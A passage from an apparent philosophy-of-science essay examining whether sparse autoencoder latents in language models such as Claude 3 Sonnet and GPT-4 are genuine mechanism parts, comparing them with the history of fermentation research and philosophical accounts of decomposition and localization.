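| Latents | Dead | Live latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

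The largest dictionary thus has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 12 times as many live ones. Some of the latents counted as dead may just be rare, because a sample of this size can easily miss a latent that activates once in 50 million tokens.

To judge interpretability, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity on new text. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the text that activated each latent or neuron matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The latents did clearly better than the neurons on both tests. They also did not simply duplicate neurons, since for 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Neurons are a weak standard of comparison, though, because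 researchers turned to latents when neurons proved hard to interpret.

A month later, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. They used TopK, initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training.

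Gao and colleagues show how much a measure of reconstruction can flatter a dictionary. The usual measure compares three values of the model's prediction loss: with its normal activations (*L*), with the reconstruction in their place (*L*ₛ), and with all the activations set to zero (*L*₀). The fraction of the loss recovered is

(*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so *L*₀ is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. If *L* were 2 and *L*₀ were 12, for example, a score of 98.2% would mean that the reconstruction raised the loss from 2 to 2.18, which is a large increase for a language model. Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. They found that it would take 10% of the computing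 power used to pretrain GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues were also more sceptical about descriptions of latents, because the automated procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used can give a high score to a description that is too broad. For example, "stop" scored well as a description of a latent that was active only at the end of phrases such as "don't stop". Gao and colleagues therefore also generated simple text patterns for latents in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, and measured how often each pattern correctly predicted activity and how much of the activity it covered. One latent's pattern was right 97% of the time but covered only 56% of the latent's activity, while another's was right 6% of the time and covered 5%.

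Another of their tests concerned effects. They ablated latents in GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible token, at that position and later ones. If *v* is the list of changes, the number of tokens affected is roughly

(Σ|*v*ᵢ|)² / Σ*v*ᵢ²

This measure equals *n* when *n* entries change by the same amount and the others do not change. Ablating a latent affected 10 to 14% of the entries by this measure, compared with 60% for a single dimension of the residual stream, so the effects of latents were much more concentrated. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10% is still thousands of tokens at each position, which is a wide effect for a part with one narrow task.

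Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better on their measures, but concluded that many of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning well enough. A latent's strongest activations are usually its best examples, so a reader who sees only those will get too favourable an impression.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's chance of having its own latent depends closely on how often its name occurs in text. The chance reaches one half when the name's frequency per token is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept whose name occurs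 once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

This makes it harder to infer the network's parts from the dictionary. Whether a borough has a latent depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and a missing latent does not mean that the network lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The frequency rule could reflect how often a word appeared in Claude's training text or in the autoencoder's. The study cannot show which, because the two sets of text were very similar.

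Templeton and colleagues think their list of features is quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training Claude did. They add that "all the features" may not be the right way to frame the goal. They also say they lack a rigorous way to check whether latents capture the model's computations, since the loss they minimized is only a stand-in for what they want to know.

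They also worry that a network may spread a feature over several layers, since little in training confines it to one. They call this cross-layer superposition. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary trained on it can combine their contributions to a feature, but not those of later layers. A latent in the middle of the network might then be only a portion of a part that continues in later layers.

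Cunningham and colleagues had been just as open about incompleteness, citing the rise in perplexity. They hoped that a complete list of a model's features, and an explanation of its computation in terms of them, might eventually let researchers guarantee that the model would not deceive people. None of the dictionaries from 2023 or 2024 came close to supporting such a guarantee.

### Dictionaries for everyone

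Training dictionaries for every layer of a model is expensive, and few researchers outside industry could afford it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), released by Google DeepMind in August 2024, is a public collection of sparse autoencoders. It covers every layer and sublayer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and selected layers of the 27B version. The autoencoders use the JumpReLU design. Most were trained on the base models, but some were trained on an instruction-tuned version of the 9B model so that researchers can compare the two.

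Gemma Scope is the only one of the five studies whose main result is a set of tools. Lieberum and colleagues evaluate the autoencoders on standard measures and call their features only "seemingly interpretable". The full set of dictionaries still matters for localization because it lets researchers look for the latents that precede and follow a given one, whereas a single dictionary in the middle of a network shows only one stage of processing.

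Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides sparse autoencoders, it includes transcoders, which are related networks that learn to predict a sublayer's output from its input. Transcoders therefore describe a step of computation instead of a single state.

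### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

The best-known result of these years concerns one of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. There were too many to inspect individually, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with short prompts. They gave the model a text about a concept, listed the latents most active on a chosen token, and read automatically generated descriptions of them. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent responded to the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

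They then checked what else activated the top latent. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They also gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example, this latent had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary. Although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text, the latent also responded to photographs of the bridge, so it could not have been tracking just a particular string of letters.

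The next step was to change the latent's strength and see what the model wrote. Templeton and colleagues split each activation vector into its reconstruction and the reconstruction error, set the latent to a fixed value *v* in the reconstruction, and left the error alone. This is the same as replacing the activation vector *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + (*v* − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the latent's normal strength and *d*ᵢ its direction. They made the change at every token and let the later layers run as usual. They call this clamping, and it is a form of steering. For the bridge latent, they set *v* to ten times the highest strength they had seen in the autoencoder's training data. Claude then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

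Templeton and colleagues based their description of the latent on texts where it was active, but they clamped it in conversations where it normally would not be. The description still predicted what the changed responses would be about. They consider this and similar results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. The experiment makes it hard to argue that the direction exists only in the autoencoder, since Claude's later layers clearly respond to it in a specific way.

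It is weaker evidence about the latent's normal task. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is an excitatory study, and the stimulation was far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues say that they usually had to exceed that range to get interesting results, but that extreme values, such as a hundred times the maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense. They suspect that raising one latent alone requires a stronger push because it normally activates together with several related ones. If so, the bridge latent usually acts together with others. Claude does not normally call itself a bridge, so this behavior, like the hum of the radio without its resistor, does not show what the latent contributes in ordinary use.

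They also compared seven latents with steering directions they made from one or two example texts by subtracting activations on unrelated text from activations on relevant text. The latents worked better in five cases and about equally well in two. The researchers caution that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples, which later studies tested.

### Direct localization

Matching the Golden Gate Bridge to one direction resembles direct localization. As with Broca's proposal about speech, we learn where to look but not how the mechanism works. The earlier layers must turn words in many languages, or the contents of a photograph, into activity along this direction, and the later layers must turn that activity into sentences about the bridge. The latent's description explains neither process. The Arabic latent in the one-layer model is better explained, because its effect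 on the output follows almost directly from the weights, but this doesn't explain how the network recognizes Arabic script.

The bridge finding achieves less than Broca's in one respect, because "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a topic and not something a person does, as speaking is. It becomes a localization only if we specify a task, such as representing the bridge for later layers to use. Sorting latents by what activates them is more like Hubel and Wiesel's sorting of visual cells, which also didn't specify the cells' tasks. Steering and ablation are attempts to identify the latents' tasks, and the comparison with Broca is fair only because of them.

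One concept can also be spread across several latents. Several latents were active on the word "Bridge", and several together represented Arabic script. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activated only on apostrophes, but other latents responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Silencing one latent may therefore leave much of a concept in place. The clamping experiment could not reveal this because it only added activity.

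Some latents in Claude have descriptions that come closer to naming a task. One activates on the names of functions that add numbers in code. It activates on a function named "bar" when "bar" performs addition or calls another function that adds, but not when "bar" performs multiplication. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this latent to five times its maximum while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The latent seems to provide later layers with information about which operation a function performs. This role is more definite than representing a topic, although it is still only one role for one part of the network.

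Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a sentence that takes several steps to work out, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated the active latents one by one to see which mattered for choosing "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they changed the question to the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Ablation removes activity that the network had while it was answering, unlike clamping a latent to ten times its maximum.

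Activity alone would have been a poor guide to which latents produced the answer, because a latent can be active on a text without contributing much to the output. The Lakers latent ranked 70th in activity on the prompt and the California latent 97th, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Across this prompt and a simpler one about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of ablating it was 0.12.

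The Bryant example is a step towards complex localization because it assigns different latents to what look like different subtasks. Templeton and colleagues describe it as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found only latents related to the wording of the input or output. All five latents also come from the same layer. Ablating them shows that each one affects the answer, but not whether the network inferred California from Los Angeles, or Los Angeles from the Lakers. To give an account like Wernicke's, researchers have to show which part passes its result to which, and this requires connecting latents across layers.

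## When scientists may change the parts of a mechanism

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoder latents after single neurons failed to match single tasks. Biologists also replace the parts in an explanation when the first ones fail, and Bechtel and Richardson treat this as a normal step in finding a mechanism. But a researcher who can always try another set of parts never has to conclude that the system has none, so researchers need a way to tell whether a new set is better or merely different.

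### Learning from failed localizations

Decomposition and localization are heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but can fail. Ylikoski explains that they assume the system is nearly decomposable and give systematically wrong answers where it isn't. On Bechtel and Richardson's account, one failed localization shows that the researcher divided the system in the wrong way or not far enough. It doesn't show that the assumption is false. Ylikoski adds that researchers can learn more from a failure than from a success, provided the hypothesis was simple. A mistake is easier to find in a hypothesis that assigns a whole capacity to one component than in one about twenty components, which can fail in many ways.

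If localizations keep failing, researchers may have misdescribed what the system does. The chapter "Reconstituting the Phenomena" in *Discovering Complexity* discusses this possibility. Ylikoski takes an example from Robert Cummins and colleagues, who suggested in 2004 that the "visual system" may be a loose collection of systems, most of which guide quick actions and do not help build a conscious picture of the scene. If they are right, the question of what each visual area contributes to that picture has no sensible answer for most areas, even if researchers have drawn the boundaries between areas correctly.

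This gives researchers a lot of freedom, and Ylikoski gives them more by letting one part serve several functions. But he requires that researchers be able to study the components separately and understand what each one does. He also accepts that repeated failures should eventually make them doubt near-decomposability, though he doesn't say how many failures that takes. In his view, cognitive neuroscience was still too young for its failures to be strong evidence against it. Interpretability researchers could say the same of their own field, but this would only excuse the failure of neurons as parts, not show that latents are better.

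### From one enzyme to a cycle

Bechtel (1986), in *Building Interlevel Theories*, follows a revision of parts that took about forty years. It concerns fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

In the late nineteenth century, many biologists believed that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner was preparing yeast extracts for medical use. The lecture slides *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* describe how he ground the yeast with sand to break open the cells and added sugar to the juice as a preservative. The juice gave off gas, so it was fermenting without living cells. Like Broca, Buchner made a direct localization: he attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. (An enzyme is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without itself being changed.)

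Zymase could not be the full explanation, because fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that zymase needed a coenzyme, a helper substance that, unlike a typical enzyme, survived heating. The juice also needed phosphate. When they added some, fermentation sped up for a while and then fell back to its slow rate, and the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the added phosphate. They found that the phosphate had combined with sugar to form hexosediphosphate, a six-carbon sugar with two phosphate groups.

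Harden and Young then wrongly concluded that hexosediphosphate was a by-product. Biochemists were looking for intermediates, the substances formed as sugar turns into alcohol, and they expected a real intermediate to occur in fermenting cells and to ferment as fast as sugar. Hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in the juice. It is an intermediate, but making the juice had destroyed enzymes that process it. Bechtel considers the speed test reasonable in itself, but it could mislead researchers when the system was more than a linear sequence of reactions.

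In 1914 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a complete sequence without phosphate. In their scheme, sugar split into two molecules of methylglyoxal, a three-carbon compound, which led to pyruvic acid. Pyruvic acid then lost carbon dioxide to become acetaldehyde, which turned into alcohol. Pyruvic acid met both requirements for an intermediate, but methylglyoxal did not, because living cells could not ferment it. Biochemists excused this by saying that cells might handle methylglyoxal differently when they made it themselves, although they had excluded hexosediphosphate for failing the speed test. Neuberg and Kerb's scheme also failed to explain why the juice needed phosphate, yet it remained the accepted account for about twenty years.

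Better parts came from research on muscle, which breaks sugar down into lactic acid through nearly the same reactions. Gustav Embden found that adding glucose to muscle juice did not increase its lactic acid output, so he suspected a different precursor. The juice produced equal numbers of lactic acid and phosphoric acid molecules, which suggested that both came from the same compound. In 1914 he added Harden and Young's hexosediphosphate, and lactic acid output rose. Otto Meyerhof later found that hexosediphosphate built up when he poisoned the process with fluoride, as expected if fluoride blocks a later step. In 1933 Embden and his colleagues proposed that hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon sugars, each with a phosphate group. Other researchers had already isolated one of the next compounds in this scheme but had taken it for a side product.

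Researchers still did not know what the phosphate was for. Contracting muscles gave off more heat than the formation of lactic acid could supply. In the late 1920s, researchers isolated two compounds, phosphocreatine and adenosine triphosphate (ATP), that release a lot of heat when they lose phosphate. Einar Lundsgaard then treated frog muscles with iodoacetate, a poison that stopped them from forming lactic acid. The muscles could still contract for a time, breaking down phosphocreatine as they did, so forming lactic acid was not the immediate source of their energy. Meyerhof and his colleagues found that ATP was a critical part of Harden and Young's coenzyme. In 1932 he and Karl Lohmann proposed that phosphate groups carry energy from the breakdown of sugar to the working muscle.

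By the end of the 1930s, biochemists had combined the two proposals. Early reactions attach phosphate to sugar, partly by using up ATP, and later reactions produce new ATP. Because the early reactions need what the later ones produce, fermentation is an integrated system in Bechtel and Richardson's sense. Biochemists also changed their description of the phenomenon. They had set out to explain how yeast makes alcohol, but *Mechanistic Ideas of Life* describes fermentation as a way for cells to extract and store energy.

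### Why the phosphate compounds were better parts

Researchers working on different problems had identified the same substances. Lohmann isolated ATP in 1929, as did Cyrus Fiske and Yellapragada Subbarow, who had started from a different question. Harden and Young found their coenzyme in yeast, and Meyerhof found it in animal cells. Lundsgaard was studying amino acid metabolism when he noticed the effects of iodoacetate. This agreement would be surprising if the substances were artefacts of one laboratory's methods.

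Interventions also had specific effects. Fluoride was informative because it made one compound accumulate, and iodoacetate because it stopped lactic acid from forming but did not, at first, stop contraction. Stopping a muscle from working would have shown very little, because any strong poison does that.

The new scheme also explained facts that had seemed unrelated, including the need for phosphate, the role of the coenzyme and the extra heat. In 1937 Dorothy Needham used it to predict a second ATP-producing reaction, because muscle extracts formed more phosphocreatine for each molecule of lactic acid than the one known reaction could account for. She and R. K. Pillai confirmed the prediction that year, and other researchers had worked out the reaction's chemistry by 1939.

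Embden's original reason for suspecting a phosphate compound was partly mistaken. He knew that working muscles release phosphate and thought most of it came from the precursor of lactic acid, but it comes mostly from phosphocreatine and ATP. So a poor reason for proposing a part does not count against the part once there is better evidence for it. Similarly, the latents of sparse autoencoders could turn out to be good parts even if some of the method's assumptions are false.

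### Craver's criteria for a real part

Philosophers have tried to state in general terms what makes some parts better than others. The most systematic attempt is in Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which gives four criteria for a real part, or component:

- Robustness: researchers can detect it with several devices that work on different principles.
- Manipulability: they can use it to change something else.
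- Plausibility: it exists in the system under normal conditions, and not only in disease or in contrived experiments.
- Stability: it has a cluster of properties that stay the same across a range of conditions.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that these criteria do not exclude arbitrary pieces. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter opens channels at one end, which starts a nerve impulse. When the impulse reaches the far end, calcium enters, and small sacs release their neurotransmitter.

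Franklin-Hall's alternative divides the neuron into four large chunks from end to end. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, each quarter changes the next, and the last one releases neurotransmitter. The model is true and every step is causal, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation. Franklin-Hall calls its fault a carving error, and distinguishes it from mistaking a correlation for a cause and from describing the neuron atom by atom. The carving problem is to find a principle that rules out such models.

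She thinks robustness does not rule out quarter-neurons, because no device detects parts as such. An electron micrograph shows roughly how dense the material is at each point, and a scientist decides which regions to count as parts. Researchers can measure a quarter-neuron's properties with several instruments, just as they can a channel's. This argument is less convincing about boundaries. Several instruments could agree on where a cell membrane is, but nothing they measure would change at the line between two quarters. However, Kalewold (2021), in *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, points out that natural boundaries don't always identify the parts. The insulating sheath around an axon, the neuron's long fibre, has gaps that expose the membrane, so it is unclear whether the sheath or the membrane is the neuron's boundary.

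Manipulability is even easier to satisfy, because stimulating or damaging any quarter can change what the neuron releases. Plausibility requires parts to exist in the healthy system, and a healthy neuron has four quarters.

Stability is the most promising of the four, and Franklin-Hall tries several versions. If a part only needs some stable properties, quarter-neurons qualify. If it needs the most stable properties possible, only the basic particles of physics qualify, and biologists could no longer count proteins as parts, because proteins are stable only in a narrow range of conditions. She therefore suggests that a part's properties should be at least as stable as the behavior they explain. Quarter-neurons still pass this test. A quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it changes, but only the properties that contribute to the behavior have to be stable, and its ability to pass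 on a signal lasts as long as the neuron works. Anyone who objects that this ability is an artificial property would need an account of good properties as well as good parts.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver also proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether something inside a system is a component of the mechanism for a behavior. It is a component if intervening on it can change the behavior and intervening on the behavior can change what it does. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses one of Craver's uses of the test. Blood flow in the brain reliably rises while a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the person from performing the task, so the change in blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

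The test can thus exclude things that make no difference, but quarter-neurons do make a difference. Franklin-Hall considers intervening on a part by changing its input or its response to input. Triggering the second quarter makes the neuron release neurotransmitter, and damaging that quarter can change how the neuron responds. Intervening on the whole by applying neurotransmitter to the neuron changes the output of every quarter, so quarter-neurons pass the test in both directions.

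Baumgartner and Casini describe another problem with the test. Craver required ideal interventions, which change one thing and affect others only through it. Nobody can intervene on a whole in this way, because changing what it does always means changing some of its parts directly. In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a replacement that combines three experimental results. Blocking the part while the normal input is present must prevent or alter the output, stimulating the part must produce the output, and the normal input must activate the part. The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments.

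The requirement about ranges is useful for steering, which can push a latent far beyond its normal strength. But a quarter-neuron could also pass the new test, because it lies on the causal path from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini add that the test can confirm components but never exclude them. For example, removing one kidney may have no visible effect on the regulation of body fluids, because the other compensates. Likewise, ablating a latent may have no effect only because something else compensates for its loss.

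Near-decomposability by itself does not exclude quarter-neurons either. Suppose that an axon consists of twelve patches in a row, each of which influences only its immediate neighbours, with a strength of 0.8. If we divide the row into quarters of three patches each, the average influence between two patches is 0.53 within groups and 0.044 between them. Groups of two, three, three and four patches give 0.49 and 0.045, which is nearly as good. Since the cuts can go almost anywhere, we learn little about the axon from their exact position. We can discover this only by comparing the proposed parts with arbitrary alternatives.

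### Replies to the carving problem

Mechanists could defer to scientists about what counts as a component. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver wrote that components are whatever a scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental. Franklin-Hall replies that this describes what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it. She compares it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as a species. Deferring to scientists also doesn't help with a newly proposed unit, because they haven't yet decided whether to accept it.

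Another reply is that good parts depend on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that different phenomena generally lead to different decompositions. If we want to know how long a signal takes to travel along an axon, it makes sense to divide the axon into equal lengths. If we want to know how a neuron turns incoming neurotransmitter into a release at the other end, dividing the neuron into quarters helps little, because each quarter also receives a signal and passes it on, and we have to ask the same question of each one. Channels need further explanation too, and Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have not said why an explanation should stop at one level. But some channels respond to neurotransmitter, some respond to voltage, and some let in calcium. Dividing the neuron into channels therefore divides its task into subtasks, which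 dividing it into quarters does not.

Kalewold replies that whether something is a good part depends on more than the individual mechanism. He first shows that a preference for fewer parts would not help, because it would favour whole neurons over quarter-neurons but would also favour treating a neuron and the gap between it and the next cell as one part. On his account, a good part must have properties that enable it to do something, must do something in the mechanism, and must belong to what he calls the explanatory mosaic, a network of explanatory relations that hold under a wide range of interventions. Neurons appear in explanations of how nervous systems evolved, how cells develop and how signalling works. Quarter-neurons appear in none of these, so they are not good parts even if they play a causal role.

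The mosaic explains why scientists are right to prefer neurons, but it is less useful for judging new parts, which start with few connections to anything. In 1914, for example, Neuberg and Kerb's methylglyoxal fitted what chemists knew about sugar better than hexosediphosphate did. A good part may therefore come to belong to the mosaic over time and need not belong at the start. Kalewold's examples also rely heavily on evolutionary history, which artificial networks lack. He thinks his condition extends to other sciences, and for a neural network the closest equivalents might be explanations of how training produced a part or why it recurs in other networks.

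None of these replies gives a general definition of a good part. Franklin-Hall herself regards the mechanistic account as unfinished, not refuted.

### A test for a change of unit

Deciding whether to replace one set of parts with another is easier than defining a good part, because researchers only have to compare the two sets with each other and with arbitrary alternatives. The history of fermentation and the quarter-neuron suggest three conditions for such a change:

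1. Independent discovery: researchers can find the same parts by methods that do not share the assumptions of the original one.
2. Selective intervention: changing the new parts within their normal range has specific, predictable effects that changing arbitrary pieces of similar size does not.
3. Simpler organization: researchers can explain the system's behavior at least as well as before, with fewer interactions to keep track of.

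Repeating an experiment does not count as independent discovery if every repetition shares the same flaw. Harden and Young could have tested hexosediphosphate in a hundred batches of yeast juice and rejected it every time, because each batch would have lacked the same enzymes. Embden's experiments on muscle were a better check because they used different tissue and measured a different product. Even independent methods can agree on something irrelevant, such as the changes in blood flow during a mental task, so agreement alone does not make something a part of the mechanism.

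Researchers need to compare a selective intervention on a proposed part with interventions on arbitrary pieces, because almost any large enough disturbance changes what a system does. For the quarter-neuron, they can move the cuts a little and repeat the experiment. If the new pieces work just as well, the original ones were not special. For a direction in a network's activations, they can make the same comparison by changing the activations by the same amount along other directions.

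Simpler organization does not mean fewer parts. Buchner's account had only one part, and the quarter-neurons form a very simple chain, but neither explains much. The phosphate scheme had many more parts than Buchner's, but its single cycle replaced several separate assumptions about phosphate, the coenzyme and heat. A dictionary with more latents than the layer has neurons could likewise simplify a network if each latent interacted with only a few others. If describing those interactions took as many numbers as there were weights in the original network, the latents might still really contribute to the network's behavior, but the network would be as hard to explain as before.

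## Whether a direction in activation space can be a part

Before weighing more evidence about latents, we need to know whether a direction in activation space can be a part. A chemist can purify an enzyme, and an ion channel has its own patch of membrane, but a direction is a pattern over many neurons, each of which also belongs to other patterns. Some machine-learning papers define localization so that latents qualify automatically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, counts an explanation as localizing if it points to components or features. That definition leaves open whether a latent is a component, which is what philosophers of mechanism want to know.

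### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" for several kinds of thing, which makes it hard to say what they claim to have located. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: neurons, directions, elements of a dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behavior). All four are inside the network, where researchers can intervene on them, but the word is also used for things outside it, such as curves or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a standard distinction from the philosophy of representation, between a representation's vehicle, which is the internal component or activity whose function is to carry information, and its content, which is whatever the vehicle represents.

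In the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, the content is the bridge and the proposed vehicle is activity along one direction in the residual stream. The localization claim is that this vehicle, and not some other activity, makes the bridge available to later layers. Showing only that Claude represents the bridge somehow would not support this claim.

The distinction also separates holism about content from holism about vehicles. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that a holistic picture of meaning in these models can accommodate the discovery of sparse autoencoder features. On a holistic picture, what one item means depends on its relations to many others. A written word's meaning, for example, may depend on the whole language even though the word occupies only a small part of the page. Holism about content therefore leaves open whether each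 vehicle is a single direction.

A direction is a fixed list of numbers. The activity along it changes from input to input, and the network's weights determine both that activity and its effects. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore divides up the weights instead. It suggests that a network may sometimes dedicate a mechanism to operating on one direction, but that other mechanisms may operate on several dimensions at once or span several layers. Directions could still be parts. Sodium ions are parts of the mechanism of the nerve impulse even though channels control their movement, and activity along a direction would be more like the ions than the channels. However, a sodium ion remains a distinct object as it moves, and it is much less clear that activity along one direction is distinct from activity along another.

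### The case against

If localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, as Silberstein and Chemero hold, then loosening what counts as a structure also loosens what counts as a mechanism. A follow-up to their paper argues that both strategies fail in most complex biological systems because of sensitivity to context and constraints from the whole system. On this view, "localization" is no longer informative if it includes assigning a task to a pattern spread over an entire layer.

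In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf gives a reason to care about where parts are located. The parts of a mechanism, like the valves and ventricles of a heart, have to be in the right places to work together. According to Weiskopf, counting "smeared-out" processes as parts makes it harder to say where a mechanism ends and what distinguishes it from its neighbours. One of his cases is ALCOVE, a model of how people categorize things by comparing them with remembered examples. If the brain stores those examples across wide regions, the "mechanism" might include large portions of the neocortex.

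He also shows that a model can be useful without its components matching separable structures, and describes three ways in which this happens:

- Reification treats something as a stable object when there is no such object. One model of sentence comprehension contains a limited quantity called activation, which stands for a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the state of the connections between neurons.
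- Functional abstraction groups processes by what they do, even if the groups cut across the system's anatomy. One model of object recognition has separate networks for corners and for axes of symmetry, although the visual cortex may have no separate map for each.
- Fictionalization adds a component that the modellers know does not exist. The same model of object recognition synchronizes its cells through links that carry signals infinitely fast.

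Latents are not fictions of this last type, because researchers calculate a latent's strength from the network's activations. Reification is a more serious possibility, because a dictionary lists "the Golden Gate Bridge latent" as if it were an item in the network, when it may only be a convenient summary of many neurons' activity. Functional abstraction fits less well, since a sparse autoencoder groups activity by its statistics and researchers look for each latent's function afterwards.

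Weiskopf holds that models of this type can still explain. Researchers can use ALCOVE, for instance, to predict how people will sort new items and how shifts of attention will change the result. He also argues that its "attentional gates", which adjust how much each property of an item counts, meet all four of Craver's criteria for real parts. Attention has stable effects, several kinds of test can detect it, experimenters can manipulate it, and it operates in healthy people. Yet a gate may have no specific location in the brain. If he is right, a latent could also meet all four criteria without being a part of a mechanism.

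Weiskopf's discussion also helps explain a puzzling title in *Discovering Complexity*, "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". As Weiskopf reads them, Bechtel and Richardson accept that the subtasks of many multilayer networks don't correspond to separate parts, but still call these networks mechanistic because simple units interact to produce the behavior. So for them, the neurons can be the mechanism's parts even though nobody can assign subtasks to them.

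### What "place" means in a network

The objection from location is weaker for artificial networks than for brains, because an artificial neuron has no physical place of its own either. Its activation is a number in computer memory, and moving that number to another address doesn't change the network's computation. The neuron has a place only in the network's wiring, meaning the weights through which it receives and sends signals.

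Directions have connections in this sense too. If a neuron in the next layer has weights *w*, adding one unit of a direction *d* to the activation vector raises that neuron's total input by *w* · *d*. We can calculate a direction's connection to every later neuron this way, which also makes the direction much easier to individuate than Weiskopf's smeared-out processes in the cortex. But having connections is a very easy test to pass, because the same calculation works for a direction chosen at random.

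Whether neurons have a better claim to be parts than other directions do depends on where in the network we look. In a layer of neurons, a non-linearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU, it turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The network's own operations therefore treat the neurons' axes differently from other axes.

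*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in the residual stream, by contrast, no operation singles out the axes, so features may lie in any direction. If we rotated every activation vector in the stream and adjusted the weights that write to it and read from it, the network would produce the same outputs from different coordinates. We therefore have no more reason to count the seventh coordinate as a part than any other direction.

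The objection thus applies to some latents more than others. Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic latent in a layer whose obvious units are its 512 neurons, and the latent is spread across them. The bridge latent is in the residual stream, which has no obvious units. Anyone who rejects the bridge latent because it lacks a place of its own would also have to reject every other direction in the stream.

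### Shared neurons

Neuroscientists regularly assign tasks to structures that are scattered or shared. Ylikoski says that complex localization does not require one continuous region, and that a dispersed localization might even make research easier by letting researchers locate the subtasks. He also allows a region to serve more than one process, but he means that several processes can use the same subtask, as several programs might use one routine for sorting a list. A polysemantic neuron that helps to represent both dogs and cheese seems to contribute to different subtasks. His argument therefore gives more support to directions than to neurons as parts, provided that each direction carries out one subtask wherever the network uses it.

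*Getting over Atomism*, by the philosopher Daniel Burnston, defends shared structures more directly. He distinguishes two ideas of decomposition. Under atomism, we should be able to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and then explain the system from those functions. Under contextualism, a part's function can change with the circumstances, and a brain is decomposable if we can say what each part does within a given context and if different parts' functions change in different ways as the context changes. Burnston agrees with Silberstein and Chemero that complex systems refute atomism, but he denies that they refute decomposition.

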